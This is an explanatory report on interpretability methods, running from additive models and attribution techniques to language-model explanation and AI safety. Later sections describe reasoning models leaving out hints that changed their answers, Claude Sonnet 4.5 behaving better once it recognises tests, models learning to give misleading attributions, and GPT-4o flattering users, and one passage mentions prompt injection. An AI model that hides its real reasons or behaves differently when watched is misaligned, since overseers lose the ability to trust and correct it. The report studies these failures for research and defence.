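Each *fᵢ* is a curve for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map for a pair of features. The loan formula has this form too, with *I*²*S* as its heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 heat maps. Its score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so a 10 percent risk corresponds to a score of −2.2. A feature that adds 1 point raises that risk to 23 percent.

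This model also learned that asthma lowers risk. The graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps also because of better care. The original study had missed both patterns. An expert can delete the asthma term without retraining, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. However, the data can't show how far to raise it, because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Deleting the asthma term may also leave part of the pattern in other terms, such as the one for wheezing, which is common in people with asthma.

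A post-hoc method could probably have shown that a neural network treated asthma as protective, if somebody had thought to check. With the additive model, a doctor doesn't have to suspect asthma in advance, because they can look through graphs of all 56 terms, which show exactly what the model computes. This advantage shrinks as models grow. The model for returns to hospital has 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show only the terms that matter most for each patient. Those contributions are exact, but a harmful rule could go unnoticed among the thousands of terms that aren't shown.

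### Many models fit equally well

One explanation for the success of readable models is the Rashomon set, the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the definition as

*R* = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε* }

*F* is the class of models being considered, *L* is the loss, *f*\* is the best model, and *ε* is the extra loss the user will tolerate.

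Rudin argues that limited data usually allow many different models to fit about equally well, and that if this group, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, under weak assumptions, a large Rashomon set must include one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets, and concludes that black boxes have no performance advantage. That conclusion is too broad, because the proofs about noise cover specific cases. They give a good reason to look for a readable model when outcomes are hard to predict, as with loan defaults or arrests, but a weaker one when the input makes the right answer clear, as in most photographs.

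Different models can predict equally well, so it is risky to draw conclusions about the world from any one of them. Suppose income (*I*) and savings (*S*) are almost equal for every borrower, so that 2*I*, 2*S* and *I* + *S* all predict repayment equally well. An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1 scores 2 under each model, but income contributes 2 points in the first model, none in the second and 1 in the third. Each explanation is true of its own model, but none shows whether income matters for repayment.

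This problem also affects readable models. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) describes the concern that equally accurate rule lists can rely on different features. One response is to report the range of a feature's importance over the whole Rashomon set, which *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) calls model class reliance. In the example, income could account for anything from none of the score to all of it.

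Rudin sees having a choice of models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them. But a lender could pick the one that is easiest to defend.

### What readable models cost

Readable models take more work to build. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

With *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least 1 percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Many problems of this kind remain hard, and an analyst still has to construct meaningful features. Rudin thinks this work costs less than a flawed high-stakes decision. However, the company that would pay for the work often doesn't suffer from the flaw, and it can't easily charge for a model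 that fits on a card.

She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal is to make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems a better start, because it would show how often readable models are as accurate as black boxes. But sellers of black boxes would have little reason to build the readable version well.

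Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three. Judges can also see what a short model leaves out, whereas Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

Being able to read a model doesn't always help people use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see inside the model were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. These results are consistent with the asthma case, in which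 experts examined a model before anyone used it, but they suggest that readable models help the people who check a model more than those who use it case by case. An applicant who is refused may also still need a plain explanation, since a complex formula isn't an adequate one under European law.

### Images and language

A short list of rules about single pixels would be useless for classifying images, and Rudin accepts that deep networks are much more accurate there. She describes a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the weighted similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from, and the similarities determine their output. But hidden layers still compute each similarity, so a viewer can't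 tell whether two heads match in shape or in colour.

Even Rudin accepts a role for post-hoc explanation of language models. In a 2026 position paper, Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses.

In August 2026, a team at the company Guide Labs reported an attempt to change this. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Like other language models, it turns text into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and its last layer converts this into a score for each possible token. Before that layer, Steerling splits the hidden state into three parts:

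hidden state = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Software tagged the training text with about 33,700 labelled concepts, and the model learned about three times as many unlabelled ones. Because the last layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each token.

A user can therefore see which concepts raised a word's score, but not how billions of parameters determined that those concepts were present. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. By their measure, labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for about 88 percent of its predictions. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100 percent, but they kept it because removing it in a smaller trial reduced the model's abilities too much.

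Before it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, used 2 to 16 times as much computation and averaged 57.8 percent. After that training, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on a partly different set of six benchmarks, while five of the same models averaged 45.4 percent.

These gaps reflect differences in data and computation as well as the effect of the concepts on performance. To isolate that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without concepts. They found a small reduction in performance that stayed constant as the models grew. The concept module made up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4 percent in Steerling. These comparisons used much smaller models, so the reduction at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

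Developers can edit Steerling's concepts, much as a doctor could edit the asthma term, but the edits can reduce the quality of its writing. In an early version, strengthening a concept made it more prominent in the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the writing quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). Further training that included such edits raised the scores for strengthened concepts to 1.25 for prominence and 1.06 for quality.

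## Do these methods work on large language models?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the input for the next step. The methods described so far mostly explain a single score for an input of modest size. A language model may process many thousands of tokens of input, and even a short answer involves dozens of predictions, each depending on the ones before.

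To explain a language model's answer, researchers first choose a number to explain. They often select a statement from the answer and use the probability that the model would write exactly those tokens. If the statement has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is the product of the three, 0.36. This number depends on wording as well as meaning. If researchers remove a passage from the input, the model might state the same fact in other words, and the probability of the original wording would fall even though the model still states the fact.

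Training is also more complicated. In *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, Schneider (2024) describes up to three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict tokens in a large collection of text, which supplies the correct outputs. Instruction tuning then uses examples of requests and good responses, and alignment tuning adjusts the model to people's preferences. An influence function assumes one training loss, so it doesn't directly apply to a model trained on three different losses in turn.

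### Which passages led to a statement?

Language models often answer questions from documents that a user or a search engine has supplied, known as the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, asked which parts of the context caused the model to write a given statement. Their method is much like LIME, with sentences in place of image patches:

1. Split the context into sentences.
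2. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, and run the model to find the new probability *p* of the original statement. Do this at least 32 times.
3. Convert each probability to log odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. These have no upper or lower limit, so a linear model fits them more naturally.
4. Use the lasso to predict the log odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

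Suppose deleting one sentence lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.1, whatever else is in the context. The log odds fall from 2.2 to −2.2, so the sentence scores about 4.4. The lasso needs few runs because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

The scores predict the effects of further deletions well. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite with three language models on three tasks and found rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 between the predicted and actual effects of deleting sentences. Computing the scores takes 32 or more extra runs of the model, which may be acceptable for checking one important answer but not for every answer a popular chatbot gives.

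ContextCite also handles repeated information better than deleting one sentence at a time. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and either is enough to keep *p* at 0.9. Deleting only one leaves *p* unchanged, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. ContextCite deletes both in about a quarter of its runs, so each gets a score of about 2.2 (ignoring the lasso's penalty). These scores correctly identify both sentences as sources, but the linear model wrongly predicts that deleting only one would lower *p*.

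A high score means that a sentence caused the statement, not that the sentence supports it. A sentence that the model misreads should score highly, which helps a person find the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. The hidden instructions had the highest score more than 95 percent of the time. In another test, the model answered questions more accurately when it tried again with only the highest-scoring sentences.

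A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the fact in training. Deleting the sentence then leaves *p* at 0.9, just as it would if the context contained a second copy. Trinh and colleagues examined this by fine-tuning language models on texts about cybersecurity and comparing how passages ranked by score before and after. The two rankings overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also tried to use the scores to identify passages that repeated the training texts, but the results were close to guessing with all four attribution methods they tested.

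A score of zero is correct if it is meant to measure whether the passage changed the output, though Trinh and colleagues consider it a failure of the methods. The score is misleading only if a reader takes it to mean that the passage is irrelevant. A reader who discarded low-scoring passages might lose the best evidence for the answer.

### Can attention make this cheaper?

Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens by a mechanism called attention. Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives every available token a weight and outputs a weighted average of information about those tokens. The model already computes these weights, so using them as an explanation takes little extra computation. Averaging them over all the heads gives good attributions for some models and very poor ones for others, probably because only some heads carry information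 that matters for the statement being explained.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learned how much to rely on each head. In their method, AT2, a sentence's score is

Σ *θₕ* × (attention from head *h* to the sentence)

where the sum runs over all the heads. They chose the coefficients *θₕ* to predict the effects of random deletions on 2,000 training examples, with 32 deletions each. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, and each new language model needs its own coefficients. After that, explaining a statement takes less than half the time of one run, and the scores predict deletions about as well as fitting a new surrogate to each answer. Compared with 32 runs per answer, AT2 pays for itself after about 2,000 answers.

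Relevance propagation needs no such training, but its original rules don't cover attention. A head's output is a sum of products, Σ *AᵢVᵢ*, where *Aᵢ* is the weight on token *i* and *Vᵢ* is the information from that token. Both depend on the input. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for the parts of a transformer that caused trouble:

- *Products.* Divide the relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then give half of each share to *Aᵢ* and half to *Vᵢ*, as Shapley values with a baseline of zero would.
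- *Softmax.* This function turns a head's raw scores into weights that add up to 1. With *N* tokens, it gives each a weight of 1/*N* even when all the raw scores are zero, so the rule lets a constant absorb some of the relevance.
- *Normalisation.* These layers divide a list of numbers by a common factor. The rule treats the factor as fixed and passes the relevance straight through.

Researchers tested one post-hoc explanation method, which ranks tokens by their relevance to the model's output, on LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced tokens from the most relevant to the least, then in the opposite order, and plotted how the model's output changed each time. The method's score is the area between the two curves. A larger area means a better ranking, and a random ranking scores about zero.

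| Method | Classifying film reviews | Predicting the next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP (sends relevance only through *Vᵢ*) | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |

AttnLRP takes little more computation than one backward pass, while deleting tokens one at a time requires running the model once for each token. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version that can be used on other architectures because it works from the record of operations that training software already keeps.

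However, the equal split for products brings back an old problem with relevance propagation, which is that two ways of computing the same function can give different explanations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives the three inputs relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6.

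You and colleagues also used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to compare AttnLRP's scores with the effect of removing each word from film reviews. AttnLRP's correlations with these effects were only 0.22 for short reviews and 0.25 for long ones, while CP-LRP's were 0.52 and 0.26. These results are weaker evidence against AttnLRP than they seem, because removing single words is a form of occlusion, which counts joint effects more than once. When they removed many words in order of relevance, AttnLRP's ranking of the words in short reviews did slightly better than the ranking from single removals (0.83 against 0.78).

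All these tests also depend on how the model responds to missing words. Deleting a sentence usually leaves ordinary text, but deleting scattered words may not. Steerling-8B, the language model with built-in concepts, avoids some of this difficulty. Madsen and colleagues trained it to fill in masked words, so text with masked words resembles its training data and makes a natural baseline.

### Which training texts led to an answer?

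In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, the compact approximation of the Hessian, and read the training passages that ranked highest. This showed that the calculation was possible at that scale, but they couldn't retrain such a model to check the rankings. The scores also seemed to depend heavily on how a passage was worded. For example, a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

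Later work has been better at testing these estimates than at extending them to larger models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier attempts to find the sources of facts. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and found documents supporting the fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar, which uses compressed gradients, was worse than keyword search at finding passages that stated a fact.

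These results are disappointing for anyone who wants a citation. They don't prove that the influence scores are wrong, because the passage that states a fact most clearly may not be the one that taught it to the model. To test that, Sindlinger and colleagues controlled what their models could learn:

1. Choose a fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, or a grammatical pattern, such as "the boy hurt himself" rather than "herself".
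2. Find the training sentences that contain it.
3. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
4. Keep the test cases that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. The first model presumably learned these from the removed sentences.
5. Check whether influence functions rank those sentences highly for the first model.

On average, the highest-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern itself. How often they did varied with the task, the size of the model and the approximation. Some of those that didn't may still have mattered. In a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical patterns, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, removing influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

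Influence functions can help researchers find groups of training texts that matter, but they can't yet dependably find the source of one answer. The evidence from retraining also comes from small models. The largest that Sindlinger and colleagues trained were versions of GPT-2 medium, which has roughly 350 million parameters. The largest model in the 2023 work had about 150 times as many. Even at this size, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the whole training set, because each sentence needs its own gradient. They left out MAGIC, the most accurate method in the earlier test on GPT-2, because it doesn't scale well to explaining many outputs.

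### Features inside the model

An explanation can also use the hidden units between a model's input and output. Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to these units in a small language model that had completed a sentence about where polar bears live with the word "Arctic". One of the most relevant units was active in texts about cold weather. When they switched it off and strengthened a unit associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This confirmed that the units affected the output. However, a single unit is hard to label because it often responds to several unrelated things.

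A sparse autoencoder looks for better pieces. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity, *h*, from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Training minimises

‖*h* − Σ *aⱼdⱼ*‖² + *λ* Σ |*aⱼ*|

where *dⱼ* is a direction, *aⱼ* is how strongly it is active, and *λ* sets the penalty for using many directions. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it. An attribution graph then connects the features. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and each link shows how much one node directly contributed to the next. The method is still feature attribution, but the features are ones that the second network learned.

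In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph therefore predicted the effect of a change inside the model, which an attribution to the word "Dallas" could not have done.

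This method requires training the second network on a great deal of the model's activity. The researchers then needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe a substitute for parts of the model, with extra terms to make up for the substitute's errors. Madsen and colleagues warn that a feature may help to rebuild a layer's activity without being a unit that the model uses. Researchers can check this by swapping features, as in the Dallas case, but only for the features they swap.

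### Can a model explain itself?

Asking the model why it gave an answer, or reading the reasoning that many models now write before answering, is far easier, but these explanations may not describe how the model reached the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the last digits and carrying the one. The attribution graph instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

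Researchers can test such explanations without looking inside the model:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign of honesty. These omissions matter because written explanations can make people accept wrong answers, as the experiments on reliance found.

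The test needs only two short runs per question. It can show that an explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the hint, but an explanation that mentions the hint may still be wrong about other things. The test also covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant. The rates depend on the model and the type of hint, so newer models than these two may do better or worse.

Written reasoning can still be useful if the answer depends on it. AT2 can test this by treating each sentence of the reasoning as a source. On a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 predicted the effect of removing those sentences about as well as methods that make many removals for each answer. A developer could use this to see which steps the final answer relied on, even if the model's explanation left them out. But AT2 can't attribute an answer to steps the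 model never wrote down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

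## What is explanation research claimed to contribute to more general AI?

Some researchers expect explanations to matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn and perform any intellectual task that people can. They make three claims: that a general intelligence must be able to explain itself, that systems generalise better if they learn from explanations, and that explaining today's models will help make advanced AI safe. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one without the others.

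### Must a general intelligence explain itself?

*Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (Świechowski, 2022) lists explainable reasoning among five things that an AGI would need and deep networks lack. It argues that an AGI should be able to describe its thinking and justify its decisions because researchers judge AGI against human intelligence, and people who solve a complex task can usually do both, except in rare cases of instinct or intuition. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota et al., 2025) adds that saliency maps and Grad-CAM give only limited insight, so an AGI would need a built-in ability to state the reasons for its decisions, though neither paper tests its claim.

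People explain themselves less well than this argument assumes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. If general intelligence required a true account of what caused each decision, people would often not meet the requirement.

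The claim is more plausible if it is about justification. A mathematician can justify a theorem with a proof that leaves out how she found it, and others can check the proof. An intelligence that could never justify its conclusions would struggle to teach anyone or to correct its own mistakes. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) tests something similar, whether one model's written reasoning guides another model as intended, and treats this as separate from faithfulness. But a useful justification can leave out the real cause of a decision, which is what people worried about safety want from an explanation.

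Current language models are evidence against the stronger version of the claim. Świechowski also wrote in 2022 that nobody had succeeded in transferring learning across a large number of very different tasks. Language models now do this routinely. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and answer questions about chemistry. Yet the tests with planted hints showed that such models' written reasoning often omits what changed their answer. Anyone who replies that these models are not yet AGI still has to explain why the remaining abilities should depend on self-explanation when so many others did not.

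### Explanations as a training signal

The idea that explanations help machines to generalise is older than modern neural networks. In the 1980s, researchers on explanation-based learning gave a program a set of rules and a single example. The program used the rules to prove that the example belonged to a category, then kept only the facts the proof needed. For example, if the rules defined a cup as anything stable and light that can hold liquid, the program could learn from one red cup that a flat base matters and the colour doesn't. The result was as reliable as the rules, which somebody had to write first.

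Neural networks learn without such rules, so later researchers tried to correct the networks' explanations directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked people to mark the parts of each input that should not matter, and added a penalty for responding to them:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × Σ (*A_d* × *slope_d*)²

Here *A_d* is 1 if a person has marked input *d* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and *slope_d* is the slope of the classes' summed log probabilities with respect to that input. If two inputs have slopes of 5 and 3 and only the second is marked, the penalty is 9*λ*. Developers later used the same kind of penalty with concept directions to repair models that relied on spurious cues.

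In one test, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network was right on 99.6 percent of the training pictures but only 55 percent of the test pictures. Trained and tested without squares, the same network scored 96 percent on the test pictures. When the researchers kept the squares but marked them as irrelevant, the network regained that accuracy.

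This works well when someone knows the cue and can mark it, but marking can take a lot of work. On a set of small artificial pictures, making the network switch from one rule to another took marks on about 1,000 examples, or 5 percent of the data. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for when nobody knows the cue. The software trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest slopes as irrelevant, and trains another network that has to rely on other inputs. On the digits with grey squares, the second network was already as accurate as one trained without squares. An expert still has to decide which network's predictions are based on the best reasons, because all the networks may do well on the available data.

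Choosing *λ* raises the same difficulty, because accuracy on held-out data that contain the cue is a poor guide. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing *λ* until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss.

### Teaching an agent with sentences

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used sentences instead of marks. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Each agent entered a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. Agents that also had to predict a sentence explaining why a choice was right or wrong succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Agents trained without explanations learned only part of the task in a two-dimensional room and did little better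 than chance in a three-dimensional one.

In another experiment, the correct object was unusual in colour, shape and texture during training, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of the three. In the test rooms, a different object was unusual in each respect. Agents that had learned without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape, or only texture, chose by that feature more than 85 percent of the time, although the rewards in training had been identical.

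Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls. Explanations of unrelated rooms didn't help, which rules out that any extra text would have worked. Making the agents reconstruct the whole image didn't replace explanations either, even though an image supplies more information than a sentence. Agents also gained nothing from receiving explanations as input, and benefited only when they had to predict them.

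The software generated these explanations automatically because it had access to the right answer, and each condition had only two to five training runs. Lampinen and colleagues add that explanations aren't necessary for learning, since agents could probably learn most of the tasks from enough data alone. Unlike post-hoc explanations, these explanations describe the task, and they help because they contain information that the rewards leave out, such as which feature matters (shape, for example). The results don't show that a true account of the agent's own workings would help it learn.

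### Does the benefit come from the explanation?

More recent experiments give a mixed answer. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to rate conversations on three qualities, such as how natural they sounded. Across six datasets and three qualities, adding written explanations to the training labels improved the model in all 18 cases. The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words. For ratings of naturalness, the average squared errors over seven test sets were:

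| Text added to each training label | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words taken from the real explanations | 0.0154 |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 |

Random words from the explanations gave nearly half of the improvement. Shah and colleagues suggest that these words acted like noise, which can stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. The real explanations did clearly better, so their content matters too. However, other language models had produced both the explanations and the ratings in the training data, so part of the improvement may come from the student model learning to imitate them more closely.

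A test published in November 2026 raises more doubt about correcting a model through its attributions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three spurious cues: a coloured square, a background correlated with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. They compared two main ways of using a mask marking the clothing. One penalised attributions outside the mask or pushed the attributions to match it. The other trained the network on extra pictures with everything but the clothing removed.

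On average, correcting the attributions put up to 14 percentage points more of the importance on the clothing. But it raised average accuracy on pictures with random cues by at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 4.8 points for training on clothing alone. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the pictures with random cues, which a developer who didn't suspect a cue wouldn't have. Neither approach worked reliably against the tint, which a mask can't separate from the clothing.

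Dembinsky and colleagues explain the gap by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it. A network can learn to produce attributions in the right place without changing much of what it relies on. In one case, a combination of methods made the network more accurate and moved its attributions towards the clothing, but the attributions became less faithful, apparently because they had changed more than the network's behaviour. This is a problem for safety as well as for accuracy, because a developer who trains a model to give good-looking explanations can no longer use those explanations as independent evidence about it.

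Other recent results are more favourable. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports that models trained to give consistent explanations and resist deliberately altered inputs had strong accuracy on new kinds of data in most of its tests. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) finds that correct explanations usually helped networks that process graphs (data made of linked items), but less precise or less complete ones sometimes did harm. The overall claim therefore seems right when a trusted teacher supplies information that the training data lack, but it is much weaker when only the model's attributions are changed.

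### Can explaining today's models make advanced AI safe?

The online essay *Transparency and AGI safety* gives several reasons to hope that explanation research could help with more general AI. Knowing how current models work might help people predict how far the same methods will scale, for example whether predicting text could ever be enough for AGI. It might also reveal bad behaviour that nobody designed. Training on difficult cases can't cover every situation, and proving that a system is safe for all inputs requires a description of all inputs. The essay therefore concludes that people will need to understand something about what happens inside the system, though it describes this as "in no way a proof". The most ambitious hope it describes is that people could read everything a model knows before using it. If the owners of a system for running a paperclip factory found that it had been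 learning about biological weapons, they could decide not to switch it on.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would detect lying, attempts to gain power and other problems. Asking a deceptive model whether it is deceptive is unreliable, so examining its internals could provide evidence that its answers can't. Amodei bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

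The essay's evidence is an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find. Explanations of image classifiers also worked much better when people knew which kind of fault to look for.

Results from feature attribution give little support to the hope that explanation research will contribute to more general AI. Attributions reveal little about how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. When a developer can test a situation, running the model is often simpler than using attribution, and researchers rarely check whether attribution does better.

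To rule out deception by looking for concepts inside a model, a company would need to know that its list of these concepts, or features, was complete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. Even a complete list might not reveal a harmful plan if each step looks harmless on its own. A partial inspection could also make a company more confident than the evidence justifies. Looking inside models may still be useful, but failing to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

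Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to several kinds of sceptic. To those who think that networks are too complicated to understand, Potts replies that biologists study systems that are harder to observe and that nobody built. Interpretability has also improved models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. But Potts concedes that safety is the hardest case. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning or suggested the solution. If responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests of behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for when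 those tests begin to fail.

### Judging interpretability by concrete tasks

Some of the field's leading researchers have since lowered their ambitions. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, according to Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview. In December 2025, Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now looked for work it could test on current ones.

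*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why its team changed its approach. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a layer's activity, but it learned far more from practical tests. For instance, the researchers expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but for the most part the classifiers didn't. The team now picks a task with a measurable result, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and tries the simplest methods first.

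Its main example comes from Anthropic. On the company's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time, partly because it had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Researchers there found a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than anything sparse autoencoders supplied.

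This is the best evidence so far for the safety claim, because the ordinary tests had stopped working and changing the model's internals partly repaired them. It isn't conclusive, since the DeepMind team itself warns that it is hard to tell whether a behaviour appears because the model no longer recognises the test or because the change had side effects.

Concrete tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it ought to lie would do well on an easy benchmark but miss a model that lies more carefully. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also objects that people can rarely foresee the uses of a major discovery. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. That is a fair reason to keep funding some open-ended research, but a company can't use it to determine whether a particular model is safe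 to release.

### Which findings carry over from supervised models?

Attribution methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients use the same arithmetic to divide any numerical score among the inputs, whether the score comes from a loan formula or a language model. In both cases, when several inputs act jointly, the credit each one receives depends on the choice of method and baseline.

None of the theorems in this report shows that explanations of general systems must fail. Günther and colleagues proved that many explanations leave a model's other predictions undetermined, but their proof covers only tabular data. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that some attributions are no better than guessing for predicting how a model responds to changes. Their result covers a wider range of networks, but it concerns small changes to numerical inputs, while a language model's input is a series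 of separate tokens. Still, it would be surprising if larger and less restricted models were easier to explain with one number per input.

Findings about how people respond to explanations may carry over better, because people will still be reading them. Persuasive explanations led people to accept wrong advice from both simple classifiers and language models. It is reasonable to worry that this gets worse when a system has much more knowledge than the person checking it, but the experiments on loan decisions and film reviews can't show whether it does.

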